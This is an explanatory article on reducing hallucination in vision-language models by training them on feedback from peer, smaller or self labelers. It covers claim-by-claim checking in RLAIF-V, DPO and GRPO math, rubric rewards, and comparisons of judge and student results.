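# Feedback from smaller or peer models for aligning large multimodal models

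## What does it mean to train a vision-language model on another model's feedback?

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. The models often describe things that are not in the image. Researchers call this hallucination, and they use the term for any statement about an image that the image does not support.

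One remedy is to train the model on feedback about its own answers. A human or a model compares several answers to the same question and marks the most accurate one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Human annotators are slow and costly, so many groups turned to large proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut the cost by taking feedback from openly available models, and in one case even from the model they were training.

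The student is the model being trained. A judge is any model that scores or compares the student's answers, and a labeler is a judge whose verdicts become training data. Whether and when a student can improve by training on feedback from a labeler no better than itself is an open research question. Such a labeler seems unlikely to help much, because it can make the same mistakes as the student. If the student describes a bench that isn't in the image, a labeler that also detects a bench will approve the description.

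### How the models take in an image, and why they describe absent things

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors, a small connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the model family described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the default encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest language model has 235 billion. The connector is a two-layer network that combines each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token.

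The language model uses the visual tokens as additional context. The training loss covers only the text the model produces, not the visual tokens (*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, 2026). The basic objective therefore rewards matching the wording of the training captions, without separately checking that wording against the image.

Some recent models depart from this design. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch alongside the language model, and Gemma-4 12B and Inkling have no encoder at all. Brown, Hoang and colleagues compared the options using the same amount of compute in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). They found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder did worse on questions about images. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) hypothesizes that the early layers of encoder-free models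 become encoders anyway.

The classic illustration of hallucination, which predates all of these models, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). A captioning model described a picture of a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," but there was no fork. The paper compares this caption with the predictions of two simpler models. A classifier that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A language model given only the preceding words of the caption ranked "fork" first, so the error came from the wording of the caption rather than the image.

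The same pull shows up in later systems. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on MSCOCO, a standard collection of labeled everyday photographs, and found that about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in the collection. Models also tend to hallucinate objects that usually appear with something in the image, such as a chair with a dining table. Prompts can cause hallucinations too. *What is the color of the chair?* presupposes a chair, and *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) treats such leading questions as a separate cause. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also attributes hallucination to weak encoders, connectors that lose detail, and a tendency to attend less to the image as the answer gets longer.

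How much of the error comes from the language side affects what training on feedback has to change. If the encoder's output already contains the information that there is no fork, the student only has to learn to use it. If the information is missing, the feedback has to improve the encoder, and a judgment on a finished sentence seems an imprecise signal for that.

*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model used in many of these experiments. It took yes-or-no questions that the model had failed and ran the encoder alone on them, measuring how closely the image matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". The encoder was right 83% of the time, and the paper concludes that it can detect the objects. But answering "yes" every time would have scored about 82%, because the reported precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply that the object was present in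 about 82% of these cases. The same figures imply that the encoder was right on only about 15% of the questions about absent objects, which are the ones that bear on hallucination.

Their other test is more convincing. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's output probabilities with and without the image. The divergence averaged 1.20 where the model answered correctly and 0.46 where it hallucinated, so its hallucinated answers were closer to what it would have written without the image. A strong language prior would produce that pattern, but so would an image encoder that passed on little useful information.

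Newer models still have the problem, at least on pictures chosen to provoke it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an expected part, such as an airplane's engines, from 118 photographs and asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the part was visible. The models correctly reported the part as present in 93% to 98% of the original photographs, but as missing in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones.

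Five measures of hallucination turn up again and again in this research:

- CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues devised, checks the objects in a caption against human labels for 80 kinds of object. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR_s is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.
- Object HalBench does much the same for long, detailed descriptions, and gives both the share of answers with a hallucinated object and the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.
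- POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists of questions such as *Is there a car in the image?* Half of them concern absent objects, picked at random, for being common, or for usually accompanying what is really there.
- AMBER has yes-or-no questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects, along with a part that scores free descriptions.
- MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions about images, and GPT-4 grades the answers with the help of human-written answers and object labels.

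If a caption reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" but the image has no bench, CHAIR_i is one third because one of the three objects named is absent, and CHAIR_s counts the caption as one failure. A caption that mentioned only the woman would score zero, the best possible score, so some researchers also report object coverage, the share of the objects in the image that a description names.

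### From a verdict to a changed model

Yu and colleagues' pipeline is a fair example of how feedback becomes training data. The student receives an image and a prompt and generates several answers, with only the random seed changing. The labeler scores each answer by counting the claims it classifies as false. Any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, one marked as better and the other as worse, and the researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt. Because both answers come from the same student under the same settings, they are similar in style and differ mainly in what they claim about the image.

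The update itself usually relies on direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The input $x$ is the image and prompt together, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the one it rejected. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The student, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the student from before this training. So $h(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$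 maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the student may drift from the reference.

The formula simplifies an older two-stage method. Developers first fitted a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score, to the comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the student's reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the known exact solution of this second stage to express an answer's reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. A comparison uses the difference between two rewards for the same $x$, so the extra term cancels and a separate reward model is not needed.

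At the start of training, the student equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss on each pair is 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The term in brackets is then $0.1\times(0.693+0.693)$, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger when the student's current ranking of the two disagrees with the labeler's. Correctness affects training only through the labeler's choice of $y_w$. So if the labeler ranks a pair backwards, the step is larger when the student had ranked it correctly.

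A fixed set of pairs also becomes less useful as the student changes and stops making the mistakes the pairs describe. Yu and colleagues therefore repeat the cycle with new answers from the latest student, which makes the data on-policy. Similar preference training is still used to reduce hallucination. *HII-DPO* (2026), for instance, uses counterfactual images meant to induce hallucinations.

Online reinforcement learning goes further and keeps the judge in the loop throughout, so that every update uses new answers and new scores. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The student samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the judge gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

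$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and a KL penalty against the reference. The group average replaces the second large network that earlier methods needed to estimate how good an answer should be. If four descriptions contain zero, one, one and two false claims by the judge's count, their rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −2, and their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the spread of rewards is smaller. That could hurt with a weak judge, since tiny differences between scores, which may be noise, end up on the same scale as real ones.

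### Who does the judging

Training works the same way whichever model gives the feedback, but the meaning of a good result depends on how capable that model, the labeler, is compared with the student. Learning from a stronger labeler is a form of distillation, which transfers ability from one model to another. Silkie, a 10-billion-parameter model, learned from GPT-4V's preferences, so its gains need no special explanation. In peer feedback the labeler is about as capable as the student, and in self-feedback one model plays both roles. The labeler then has no extra ability to pass on, so any improvement has to come from something else, perhaps from the fact that checking a statement is easier than writing a good description. A weaker labeler is the hardest case, because it will sometimes mark the student's correct answers as wrong.

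Researchers apply these terms loosely. Yu and colleagues present their work as learning from peers, but their main experiment is much closer to distillation. The labeler, LLaVA-NeXT, has 34 billion parameters, and the student, LLaVA-1.5, has 7 billion. Before any feedback training, the labeler hallucinated in 12.6% of its Object HalBench answers and the student in 54.5%. Their second experiment is self-feedback, because the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM labels its own answers.

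"Smaller" is also ambiguous. It can mean fewer parameters, lower accuracy or an earlier generation, and a model can be smaller in one sense but not another. OmniLMM has about a third of LLaVA-NeXT's parameters, yet it answers 86.5% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions correctly, against 81.4% for the larger model. OmniLMM does worse than LLaVA-NeXT on Object HalBench, where it hallucinates in 19.4% of answers, and on MMStar, a test of general ability, where it scores 39.7 against 51.6, so whether a labeler is weaker depends on the task. An older model isn't necessarily less accurate either. Li and colleagues list OSCAR, a small captioning model from before the era of large language models, at 13.0% on CHAIR_s, where lower is better, and the newer, larger LLaVA at 32.7%, although that comparison is rough because the score varies with prompt wording and caption length.

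The study of weaker labelers began with text and chess. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising models more capable than themselves, and had small language models supervise large ones. They first trained a small model on true labels and measured its performance. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained the same large model on true labels, as a ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization is their name for what happens when the large model, taught by the small one, outperforms its teacher. The performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula, says by how much:

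$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the large student trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same student trained on true labels gets 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6, because the student gained 12 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with true labels.

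When a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 labeled language tasks for GPT-4, plain training typically recovered around half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that favors the student's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues explain that a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so rough labels are enough to draw it out. But the student may instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that, for regression problems and under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The gain therefore depends on the student copying its teacher imperfectly, and training too long on weak labels can erase it.

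Applying this to images requires care. Calculating a PGR requires a student trained on true labels, which for long image descriptions means a large amount of carefully checked text. Without that text, a study can show that a student outperformed its labeler but not what share of the possible gain it achieved. The ratio is also of little use for measuring peer feedback, because two equally able models trained on the same true labels would leave no gap to recover. Elicitation assumes that the student already has the relevant knowledge, which for visual detail depends on what the encoder passes on, and that is not settled. Of the three kinds of task that Burns and colleagues tried, training reward models for ChatGPT was the most like labeling preference pairs, and weak supervision recovered particularly little of the gap there.

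## How does checking one claim at a time make a weak labeler usable?

A detailed image description can contain a dozen statements, most of them true. A labeler that grades the whole description has to find the false statements and weigh them against the rest in a single judgment. When Yu and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT grade whole answers, training on the grades barely changed the student. Training on the same model's judgments of one statement at a time cut the share of answers with a hallucinated object from 54.5% to 20.6%.

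### From an answer to a preference pair

Yu and colleagues build their preference pairs from several answers that the student gives to the same prompt under the same settings. Their way of scoring these answers, which they call divide-and-conquer, has four steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that make sense by themselves. It leaves out opinions.
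2. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20," for example, becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The labeler receives the image and one question at a time, and the researchers record how probable it makes the answers "yes" and "no".
4. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. An answer's score is the number of rejected claims with a minus sign in front, and answers with equal scores give no pair.

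In symbols, an answer $y$ with claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$ gets the score

$$S(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_i)>p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A "no" at 51% therefore costs the answer as much as a "no" at 99%.

A small language model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, splits the answers and writes the questions. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version. The fine-tuned model works on text alone, so only the labeler receives the image.

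An answer with fewer claims has fewer that can be rejected, so counting rejections alone would favor short answers. The researchers therefore dropped pairs whose preferred answer was too short, so that preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. They ran four rounds of feedback and training, with 4,000 prompts per round. For the 7-billion-parameter student, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight A100 processors and training took 6.

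Scoring an answer by its number of rejected claims works better than scoring it by their share of all claims. With shares, an answer with two rejected claims out of ten (20%) scores better than an answer with one out of four (25%), so adding safe statements can improve the score. In Yu and colleagues' test, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made by counting and 83.3% of the pairs made with shares. The students trained on the count-based pairs hallucinated in 13.3% of their Object HalBench answers, compared with 27.1% for those trained on the share-based pairs.

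The method also samples both answers from the student under the same conditions. When the researchers replaced the preferred answers with human-written ones, hallucination on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. They suspect that the student learned superficial patterns in the text instead.

### How much the decomposition contributes

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of splitting responses into claims by keeping the same labeler and changing only the form of the judgment. They also tried a smaller labeler, OmniLMM, and an equal amount of data from *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which contains more than 82,000 prompts with preferences from GPT-4V. The student was always LLaVA-1.5 7B.

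| Source of the preference pairs | Human agreement with the pairs | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback training | – | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Whole-answer grading also left the student's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions at 73.5%, exactly where it had started.

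The agreement figures are inflated because they count ties as agreement. A pair counts as correct if people find the labeler's preferred answer at least as good as the one it rejected. If people considered a third of the pairs equally good, a labeler that flipped a coin would reach 66.7%, because it would get all of the ties and half of the rest right. The whole-answer grades may therefore have contained almost no information.

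The sample may also have been small, since 96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7% are what 29, 27, 25 and 20 out of 30 would give. If there were only 30 pairs, the larger and smaller labelers differ by just two pairs. The students' hallucination rates are stronger evidence, and they differ a lot.

The student that learned from OmniLMM hallucinated more than the one that learned from LLaVA-NeXT, even though OmniLMM answers AMBER's yes-or-no questions more accurately and a labeler in this method only answers such questions. This may be because claims from real answers cover more than AMBER's questions, including written text and fine detail, and LLaVA-NeXT has higher general ability. A benchmark score for object questions is apparently not enough to pick a labeler.

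The comparison with GPT-4V doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT is the better judge. VLFeedback contains answers from off-the-shelf models, while the other pairs contain the student's own answers. The student may have learned less from VLFeedback because the mistakes in it were made by other models.

Another experiment suggests that the form of the question matters a lot. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the same LLaVA-NeXT model, also called LLaVA-1.6, as a detector of hallucinated segments. Its recall was 100% but its precision was only 55.5%, meaning it flagged nearly every segment, accurate or not. With a different prompt and different material, the same model produced pairs that people almost always accepted.

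Jing and Du (2024) argue in *FGAIF* that a model is less likely to hallucinate when it only has to give a short verdict. Asking about each claim separately also removes the rest of the description, so the preceding words can't lead the model to report an object that isn't in the image.

But yes-or-no questions can expose a labeler's bias toward "yes". Jing and Du list the original LLaVA 7B as answering "yes" to 99.2% of POPE's questions, though half of them concern objects absent from the image. Such a labeler would reject almost no claims, so nearly all answers would tie, leaving very little to train on.

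### Why wrong verdicts can still give right pairs

Suppose the student gives two answers of eight claims each, with one false claim in the first and three in the second. A mediocre labeler rejects false claims 70% of the time and true ones 10% of the time. On average, it rejects $0.7+7\times0.1=1.4$ claims in the first answer and $3\times0.7+5\times0.1=2.6$ in the second.

If its errors are independent, the labeler puts the two answers in the right order in about 70% of cases, ties them in 19% and gets the order wrong in 11%. Ties produce no preference pair, so about 87% of the pairs are right. The labeler judges all 16 claims correctly only about 7% of the time, but most of its errors don't change the order, which depends only on which answer has more rejected claims.

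Changing one assumption at a time shows what this result depends on:

| Assumption | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Remaining pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 19% | 11% | 87% |
| The labeler rejects 30% of false claims and no true ones | 52% | 37% | 10% | 84% |
| The worse answer has two false claims instead of three | 54% | 27% | 20% | 73% |
| The labeler rejects all three false claims in the worse answer or none of them | 68% | 12% | 20% | 77% |
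| The labeler rejects the worse answer's false claims only 10% of the time | 18% | 28% | 54% | 25% |

A labeler that misses most false claims but never rejects a true one does nearly as well as the original. It loses data mainly to ties, and more sampling can replace the lost data. Answers of similar quality are harder to rank.

Errors do more damage when they are related, as the false claims in one answer often are. For example, a student that invents a bench may add that it is wooden and that a woman is sitting on it. A labeler that also mistakenly detects a bench will probably accept all three claims. If the labeler still catches most of the errors in the better answer, three quarters of the remaining pairs have the worse answer marked as preferred, as the last row shows.

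Training on many pairs reduces the effect of random labeling errors, but not of consistent ones. If the labeler is wrong about benches at random, its mistakes favor invented benches in some pairs and count against them in others. If it consistently marks absent benches as present, every such pair trains the student to invent them. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't correct consistent errors, because the same labeler checks every claim against the same image.

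### What a count of false claims leaves out

The labeler can only reject claims that the student makes, so it never penalizes omissions. If it sometimes rejects true claims, it also penalizes thorough answers. Given two entirely accurate answers, one with four claims and the other with twelve, the labeler from the example, which falsely rejects 10% of true claims, prefers the shorter one in 83% of the cases that don't end in a tie.

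Yu and colleagues' length filter removes much of this advantage, but an answer can still say less about the image in the same number of words. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that their trained 7B model wrote captions about as long as before, but that object coverage fell from 80.5% to 68.4%.

Some claims also need to be checked together. Suppose an answer says the man in red is holding an umbrella and the man in blue is holding a leash, when it is the other way around. If the splitter writes "A man is holding an umbrella" and "A man is holding a leash," both claims are true and the error has disappeared. The splitter's prompt requires self-contained sentences, but the method relies on an 8-billion-parameter model to keep every detail that identifies each man. The same problem affects comparisons, sequences of events, and conclusions that don't follow from the facts before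 them.

The splitter can also fail in simpler ways. If it drops a false claim, the student isn't penalized for it, and if it writes the same claim twice, one mistake counts twice. Negative statements can also cause problems because the prompt for writing questions keeps words such as "not". "The man is not wearing a hat" becomes something like "Is the man not wearing a hat?", and a bare "no" could mean either that the claim is wrong or that the man has no hat on.

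Finally, every rejected claim costs the same. A wrong shade of blue counts as much as an invented person.

### Feedback on where the error is and how serious it is

A preference pair doesn't identify which of the student's claims were false. The student can learn this only from the differences between many preferred and rejected answers. Jing and Du instead attach the feedback to the segment that contains the error. They split each answer into short segments and have ChatGPT list the objects, attributes and relations in each one. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each of these against the image. ChatGPT handles only the text, so the visual judgments come from an open model of about the student's generation.

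With these labels, Jing and Du train three reward models, one for each kind of error. They use them in PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. If token $t$ is the last one in segment $i$, the student receives the reward

$$r_t=-\left(w_o r_o^i+w_a r_a^i+w_r r_r^i\right)$$

where $r_o^i$, $r_a^i$ and $r_r^i$ are the outputs of the object, attribute and relation models for that segment and the $w$'s are fixed weights. Every other token receives zero.

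On MMHal-Bench, the student hallucinated in 36% of its answers with the three reward models, 60% with a single general one, and 67% without the reinforcement learning. Of the three, removing the object model raised the rate most, to 56%. The differences on CHAIR were smaller. CHAIR_i, for example, was 3.9% with three reward models and 4.7% with one. As in Yu and colleagues' ablation, a single model that scored whole answers helped little.

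Xiao and colleagues also score the severity of each error. They first had proprietary models label the types of error in each sentence of a set of answers and rate each error as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3). GPT-4V checked answers to complex questions against the image, while GPT-4 checked descriptions against existing human annotations of the objects in the image. The researchers then trained an open model to detect errors in the same way. This detector marks the errors in a student model's answer, LLaVA-1.5 13B rewrites the answer without them, and the two versions form a preference pair.

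Their training method, HSA-DPO, changes the DPO loss by one factor:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-s\,h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

As before, $h$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The new factor $s$ is meant to penalize serious errors more. It is the average severity over all sentences of the rejected answer, with accurate sentences counting as zero. But an answer with one major error in eight sentences has $s=3/8$, while ordinary DPO in effect uses $s=1$. The new loss therefore pushes mostly accurate rejected answers down less than ordinary DPO does.

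The ablation suggests that finding the errors matters far more than weighting them by severity. With the full method, 5.3% of the student's Object HalBench answers contained a hallucination, compared with 6.7% without the severity factor and 42.1% when the rewriter didn't have the detector's findings. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using human annotators. The detector learned its task from GPT-4 and GPT-4V, however, so this is not peer feedback.

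A later experiment found no benefit from the weighting. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released. Ordinary DPO lowered hallucination on Object HalBench from 53.0% to 37.7%, and the severity-weighted version lowered it to 38.0%. These are single runs with much smaller improvements than in the original, so they don't rule out a small benefit.

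Alqahtani and colleagues also had two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, check the pairs. Both models rejected the same 568 pairs (7% of the total) with one prompt and the same 1,254 (15%) with another. Some of the rewritten answers probably kept an error, gained a new one or lost something useful, but the estimate of how many depends on the prompt.

Claim checking has since been used to train at least one widely capable open model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, applied the RLAIF-V procedure to images and video in the last part of training. They also used claim checks earlier, to filter the examples from which the model learned long step-by-step reasoning.

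The finished 8-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 9.3% of its Object HalBench answers, against 17.0% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the claim checks contributed. Splitting answers into claims is harder for video. "He opens the door and then picks up the bag" becomes two claims that are both true even if the events happened in the opposite order, so the splitter needs to add a third claim about the order to catch that error.

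### Checklists that reward completeness

Rubrics address the problem of omissions. A rubric in this sense is a checklist for one particular image, and the judge goes through the items on the list instead of the claims in the answer. *RubiCap* (2026) uses rubrics to train models that write detailed captions. A language model decides whether the caption meets each of $M$ criteria, and the reward is

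$$G=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\hat y_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m}$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$, and $\hat y_m$ is 1 if the caption fully meets it and 0 if not. The student then trains on this reward with GRPO.

Suppose an image shows a dog and a woman on her phone, with no bench, and the rubric gives the woman a weight of 3, the phone 2 and the dog 1. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 5/6 despite the invented bench, while "A woman" scores 3/6. Counting false claims reverses this ranking because only the longer caption contains an error. The two methods complement each other because a rubric penalizes omissions, but it penalizes invented details only if one of its criteria covers them.

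*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. The researchers had frontier models write rubrics for about 300,000 prompts. Each rubric separates essential criteria from additional ones, and each criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. An open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, gives no credit, half credit or full credit on each criterion three times, and the researchers take the median. A preferred answer must meet nearly all of the essential criteria, and a rejected one must clearly fall short on at least one.

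The rubrics raised this judge's average accuracy on five sets of preference comparisons from 71.7% to 74.8%, nearly the same as GPT-5.4's 74.9%. Asking the judge to reason step by step without a rubric lowered its accuracy to 69.2%, so the gain did not come from more reasoning alone. On one of the five sets, however, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 69.1% with the rubrics.

The student was the same Qwen model. Training on rubric-based pairs raised its average score on three tests with diagrams, charts and science questions from 81.1 to 82.7, while training on pairs that reflected only the outcome lowered it to 75.8. These tests measure whether the student answers questions correctly and provide little evidence about hallucination in free descriptions.

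Other groups combine the two ideas or change the checklist over time. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses atomic visual claims, sorted by category, as the items to score. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) adapts the checklist to the student's current captions during training. That could help because a fixed checklist stops distinguishing between answers once the student meets all its criteria.

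A good rubric also supplies knowledge the judge may not have. In Yu, Hong and colleagues' version, the reference answers come from human annotations or frontier models, and the 30-billion-parameter judge compares the student's answer with them. This is easier than checking a claim against the image alone, but part of the improvement then comes from stronger supervisors.

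## Do students become better than smaller or weaker labelers?

Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student hallucinated less than the model that labeled its answers, although that labeler was larger and generally more capable. The evidence about smaller labelers comes from other experiments, most of which measure helpfulness or reasoning.

Those experiments should instead measure how much the feedback improved the student, because a student that was better than its judge before training will usually still be better afterward.

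The judges also work in different ways. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) trained judges to compare whole answers, and compared them with an older reward model from the LLaVA-RLHF project. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small reward model to make preference pairs for a larger student, the base of the model in *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025). *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to score each step of a solution and used it for best-of-N selection, in which the student gives N answers and the judge picks one, without training the student. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) did the same with a newer judge. Alibaba's Qwen team used an older model as one of the judges for its much larger Qwen3-VL.

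| Judge | Student | Kind of feedback | Result | Is the judge smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Preference pairs from claim checks | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination: 54.5% to 10.5% | No |
| OmniLMM 12B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Preference pairs made from OmniLMM's answers | Less hallucination | Barely |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Preference pairs from comparisons | WildVision-Bench: 54.0 to 67.3 | Same size |
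| LLaVA-Critic 72B | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Preference pairs from comparisons | WildVision-Bench: 51.7 to 70.0 | Same size |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model, about 13B | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Preference pairs from scores | WildVision-Bench: 51.7 to 65.2 | Yes |
| Skywork-VL Reward 7B | Base of Skywork R1V2, 38B | Preference pairs from scores | MathVista: 69.2% to 73.5% | Yes |
| VisualPRM 8B | InternVL2.5 78B | Selection from 8 answers | Average of seven benchmarks: 46.0 to 51.9 | Yes |
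| VRPRM 8B | InternVL2.5 38B | Selection from 8 answers | Average of six benchmarks: 48.9 to 72.0 | Yes, but newer |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B or Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Rewards based on a reference answer | No comparison without the judge | Yes, for Qwen2.5-VL |

Only the LLaVA-RLHF, Skywork and Qwen rows show a clearly smaller judge helping to train a larger student. In the two InternVL2.5 rows, the student does not change.

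### A student that hallucinates less than its labeler

This table compares the student from Yu and colleagues' main run with its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT:

| Measure | Student before | Student after | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 63.5% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
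| AMBER, yes-or-no questions answered correctly | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% |
| MMStar, general ability | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 |

In MHumanEval, people check the answers to 146 prompts from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. The percentages correspond to 98 hallucinated answers for the student before training, 65 after training, and 78 for the labeler. The student's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the labeler could be. The student also leads by only about two points on each of Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. So it has at least caught up with its labeler on hallucination, and is probably slightly ahead.

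The student did not catch up with its labeler on AMBER, whose yes-or-no questions resemble those the labeler answers when it checks claims. The student apparently learned to leave false claims out of its descriptions without learning to check claims as well as its labeler. Its general ability also stayed far below the labeler's.

Some other abilities declined. Xiong and colleagues report that the same student's MME scores fell from 1,510.7 to 1,362.7 for perception and from 348.2 to 302.9 for reasoning. On MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills such as reading text and doing arithmetic, its score fell from 31.1 to 26.7. The small rise on MMStar is therefore not a reliable sign that the training preserved general ability.

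Preference pairs can also help models other than the one that wrote the answers. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and two versions of MiniCPM-V on the pairs from the first round of OmniLMM's self-feedback. This reduced hallucination in these models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM.

The 13-billion-parameter student is slightly larger than OmniLMM but probably not more capable at this task, since OmniLMM hallucinated far less than the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 before any feedback training. The transfer is more useful as evidence that pairs made from another model's answers can work, although the same group's comparison with VLFeedback suggested that students learn more from their own mistakes.

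### Smaller judges for larger students

Skywork-VL Reward is the clearest published case of a small judge helping to train a larger vision-language model to reason. The judge has 7 billion parameters and the student has about 38 billion. The student combines a 6-billion-parameter image encoder with QwQ-32B, a language model for long reasoning.

The training method, mixed preference optimization (MPO), adds two terms to the DPO loss. One scores each answer separately as good or bad, and the other trains the student to reproduce the preferred answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried three judges and measured the student on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images:

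| Judge used for MPO | MathVista |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 71.8% |
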